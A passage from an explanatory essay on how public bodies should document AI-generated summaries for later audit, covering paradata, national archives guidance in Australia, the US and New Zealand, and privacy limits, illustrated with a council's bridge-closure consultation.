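Murray and Sternfeld point out that these records, like Content Credentials, often get lost when someone copies a file to a website or social media. If a newspaper prints the ambulance finding, its readers can't trace it back to the PREMIS record unless the council publishes a reference number with it.

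### Paradata

An auditor also needs to know how people made a record, including choices that don't appear in it. Archivists use the term "paradata" for documentation of this process. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) explains that InterPARES uses the term for information about the procedures and tools that produced or processed something, and about the people who carried out the work.

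The idea of paradata comes from survey research, where it has been used longest. In the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper realised that computerised questionnaires could record respondents' keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling as well as their answers. Researchers used these data to judge the questionnaire. If many people go back and change one answer, for example, the question may be confusing. In June 2008, the US National Center for Health Statistics first published a paradata file for its National Health Interview Survey, alongside the main results for 2006. This let other researchers examine how the interviews had gone.

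The 19-second median review time in the test of Consult is paradata too, and nobody could have worked it out from the final themes.

Specialists in digital reconstructions of historic sites adopted the term for a different purpose. A 3D model of a ruined building mixes archaeological evidence with guesses, and viewers can't tell them apart. Under the London Charter, a set of principles for such work, makers should document their sources, reasoning and creative decisions. This kind of documentation is closer to what a synthesis needs, because a fluent sentence can also hide which parts rest on evidence.

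Some people doubt that archivists need the word "paradata". Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage, called the line between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference", and an expert panel on US statistics found it "meaningful, but nebulous". Mudge still wanted makers to document their process, so the dispute is mainly about vocabulary. The council could file the officer's reason for rejecting a draft under either name.

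Cameron and colleagues argue that paradata can help archivists specify what they need from AI developers. They base their position paper on existing literature and don't test whether paradata helps anyone trace a mistake. *Archivist in the machine* (2023) also recommends paradata for explaining what AI does in an archive.

In the project's current phase, InterPARES Trust AI, a comparative study by Cameron, Franks and colleagues found that paradata comes both from the people who design and introduce AI systems and from the systems themselves. An auditor should distinguish the two sources and still treat a model's explanation of its own answer as weaker evidence than a log.

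RIMPA (2025), an Australasian association for records managers, draws on the same project to recommend collecting paradata throughout a system's life. For the bridge, that would include why the council chose the model and how the council tested it. If the tests showed that the model often confused noise with delay, the results could be more useful to an auditor than another copy of the prompt.

### What national archives tell agencies to keep

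Murray and Sternfeld's February 2026 white paper, from a group led by the Library of Congress, urges libraries, archives and museums to apply established principles to AI by recording where a file came from, documenting any changes AI made, and protecting the file's authenticity up to the point of use. To support this, it calls for research, partnerships, pressure on software suppliers and open sharing of results. It raises difficult questions, such as how much of a model's training data a record should describe, but leaves most of them to future work.

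Government guidance is more specific. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in September 2026, asks agencies to preserve the same four characteristics as ISO. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* in August 2026. The New Zealand Government publishes example scenarios and refers agencies to Archives New Zealand for authoritative advice.

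| Material | Australia | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Keep if needed to explain an output the agency keeps, or a decision | Likely a record if saved in an agency system and shared or used for official work | Keep if needed to understand how the AI produced a draft |
| AI drafts | Keep if they contribute substantially to a significant record | An agency may destroy an intermediary record once it has created the next one | Keep if they contributed meaningfully to the final version |
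| Unused outputs | Agencies can generally destroy them | Likely not a record | Keep a sample from pilot projects |
| Human review | Label unreviewed AI content as AI-generated and unconfirmed | No specific rule | Keep evidence of staff review and approval |

Under all three approaches, agencies judge AI material by its use and value. This is sensible because the important chats would be hard to find if an agency kept every one. But agencies are also allowed to delete some of the material an auditor would need to trace a conclusion back to its inputs.

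To trace errors through research agents, Hirsch and colleagues relied on the notes that one model passed to the next. Under the US rule, an agency could treat those notes as intermediary records and destroy them as soon as the final report existed. The rule doesn't require this, and an agency can keep material it needs for legal or business reasons. NARA gives the example of an agency whose staff use AI to search for documents after a freedom of information request. The agency may decide to keep the prompts in case it later has to explain the search in court.

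Unused outputs can also matter. Suppose an officer runs the same prompt five times. Four answers say that most residents have no strong view, and the fifth, which the officer uses, says that the closure delays ambulances. Under the US guidance, the other four are probably not records, so nobody has to keep them. The prompt and answer on file would then be authentic, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the answer was unusual.

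The rules on drafts are also hard to apply. Under the New Zealand test, staff must judge whether a draft influenced the final document, and under the Australian one, how much it contributed. Staff will probably compare the two texts, but similar wording doesn't prove influence, and a draft can shape a decision even if none of its sentences appear in the final document. An officer who reads the ambulance finding and then writes a report about road safety in their own words may not think to keep the draft.

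Australia sets a higher standard for AI built into the systems agencies use to make decisions. These agencies may need to keep individual outputs, inputs, source data, logs and test results. If they can't get enough evidence from the technology, the National Archives of Australia tells them to analyse the risks and consider whether the technology is suitable. A tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser would probably fall under this standard in Australia, because its summaries inform decisions about individuals. The Archives also asks agencies to consider keeping the instructions and activity logs of AI agents, although specific advice on agents is still to come.

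### What the council should keep

The US and Australian guidance applies to national agencies, so it wouldn't bind a local council even in those countries. No single standard gives a full list for an AI synthesis either. Combining their requirements with InterPARES's criteria gives the following:

| What to keep | Details for the bridge | Main criteria served |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | All five statements in their original form, with arrival times, plus anything a filter removed | Authenticity and integrity |
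| Prompt | The exact text sent to the model, including the officer's added line and the order of the statements | Reliability and integrity |
| Model version and settings | The provider's full version name, the date, and settings such as temperature, with an explanation | Reliability and usability |
| Retrieved passages | The text the model received from any search, since a web page may change | Reliability and integrity |
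| Intermediate notes | Lists of themes, summaries of batches, and notes passed between models | Reliability |
| Output | The model's original answer, and any other answers the officer compared it with | Authenticity and integrity |
| Human edits and approvals | The text before and after each edit, with the name, date and reason | Authenticity and reliability |
| File number and links | One reference that connects all these items with the council's decision | Authenticity, through the archival bond, and usability |

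The inputs need the most care because the council can't recreate them. For example, an auditor could check the decision to remove automated responses from the vaping consultation only if someone had kept those responses and their arrival data. The council also needs to keep the model's answer separate from the edited version. If the model wrote "may delay ambulances" and the officer deleted "may", the error is the officer's, but an auditor could see that only by comparing the two versions.

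These items don't need to be kept in the AI tool. The National Archives of Australia warns that AI tools usually lack proper record-keeping functions and tells agencies to move important material into a system that has them. InterPARES cautions that controls protect a record only within the system that applies them. The export should therefore include the dates, names and links as well as the text.

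The file should also show how well each detail has been checked. FADGI asks institutions to distinguish between information they have verified, claims from an identified source, and information that nobody can verify independently. If the hash of statement 2 matches the one taken on arrival, the statement is verified as unchanged. The model version is usually a claim by the provider. The officer's note that they read all five statements before approving the finding is also a claim, though an access log might support it.

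### Can an authentic record be false?

Archivists accept that an authentic record can be false. Murray and Sternfeld state that a record's authenticity doesn't establish the truth of its content, which researchers and subject experts have to judge. This division of work is reasonable because an archivist who corrected a resident's false statement to a council would destroy the evidence that the council had received it.

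Archival standards are less satisfactory on reliability. Under ISO 15489-1, a record is more reliable if it was made by someone with direct knowledge of the facts or by a system that the organisation routinely uses. Routine use is good evidence that a payment system is reliable, because customers and accountants soon notice wrong amounts. But a language model can be used routinely while people report few of its errors, as happened with the Home Office's asylum summaries.

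A model also has no direct knowledge of the bridge. When a paramedic writes down a delay, readers can ask whether the paramedic was there and had a reason to lie. With a synthesis, they can instead compare it with the statements and look at how often the tool makes mistakes on similar material. The council should therefore file its test results with the finding, and shouldn't treat a complete log as evidence that the finding is right.

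Better records could make this worse. Murray and Sternfeld worry that people will read automated signs of authenticity as endorsements of the content. A resident who sees a valid signature and a long list of sources may well assume that someone checked the conclusion. A plain label such as "AI-generated, not checked against the statements" would reduce that risk.

### What if nobody can run the model again?

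Providers withdraw old models, and even the same version may give a different answer on a second run. Under the US guidance, an agency doesn't have to preserve commercial products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, because they are not federal records. Models and code that an agency writes itself, or pays a contractor to write, are likely to be records. A council that followed this rule would not keep the commercial models it used.

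By archival standards, a record doesn't have to be repeatable to be trustworthy. Nobody can rerun a council meeting, but people still trust the minutes if the right person wrote them at the time and nobody has changed them since. InterPARES bases its presumption of authenticity on how an organisation made and kept a record, and all of that evidence can be preserved after the model is gone.

This works for checking what the model received and wrote. It doesn't help determine which statements influenced the output, because every test that deletes or edits a statement requires running a model. Minutes similarly show which arguments councillors heard but not which one changed their votes, though an auditor can at least ask the councillors.

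The council could avoid much of the problem by testing the finding before publication. It could rerun the model several times without the two ambulance statements and file the prompts and answers with the rest of the records. The results would then remain available after the provider withdrew the model. This would take little work for one important finding, but the council would have to guess which findings people will later dispute. Alternatively, it could use an open-weight model and save a copy of the weights and the software needed to run them. This would allow later tests, although experience with old file formats under OAIS suggests that the software will need maintenance.

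### Privacy and the duty to delete

A complete file would contain a lot of personal information. Statement 1 mentions a man's medical emergency, and statement 3 describes what someone hears under their own window, which could help a neighbour identify them. Process records would also show which officer rejected a draft and how long they spent reading. Murray and Sternfeld warn that such details can become more revealing over time, as AI systems combine them across collections and find unexpected patterns.

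The National Archives of Australia says that keeping everything also raises costs, exposes sensitive information for longer, slows replies to freedom of information requests, and makes official records harder to find. It notes that some AI assistants keep chat logs permanently unless someone changes the settings. It advises saving the parts of a chat that matter, setting a deletion date for the rest, and being able to suspend deletion during a court case, an inquiry or an information request.

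That last safeguard works only if the dispute begins before the deletion date. The council could base that date on how long people have to challenge the decision, plus time for an auditor to start work. A decision to demolish the bridge would justify a longer period than an internal summary of opening hours.

Access controls can solve part of the conflict without deleting anything. The council could keep the original statements in a restricted file and publish versions without personal details. FADGI recommends documenting what an institution has removed and keeping the link to the source, so that readers know the version is edited. An auditor with permission could then compare the two and check that nobody had removed the mention of the ambulance delay along with the name.

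Sometimes the council will have to delete a statement anyway, perhaps because the resident has a legal right to demand it. It could still keep a short entry with the file number, the date and the legal reason. If an auditor later saw only four statements behind the finding, the entry would show that the model had received a fifth and that its absence was not a sign of tampering.
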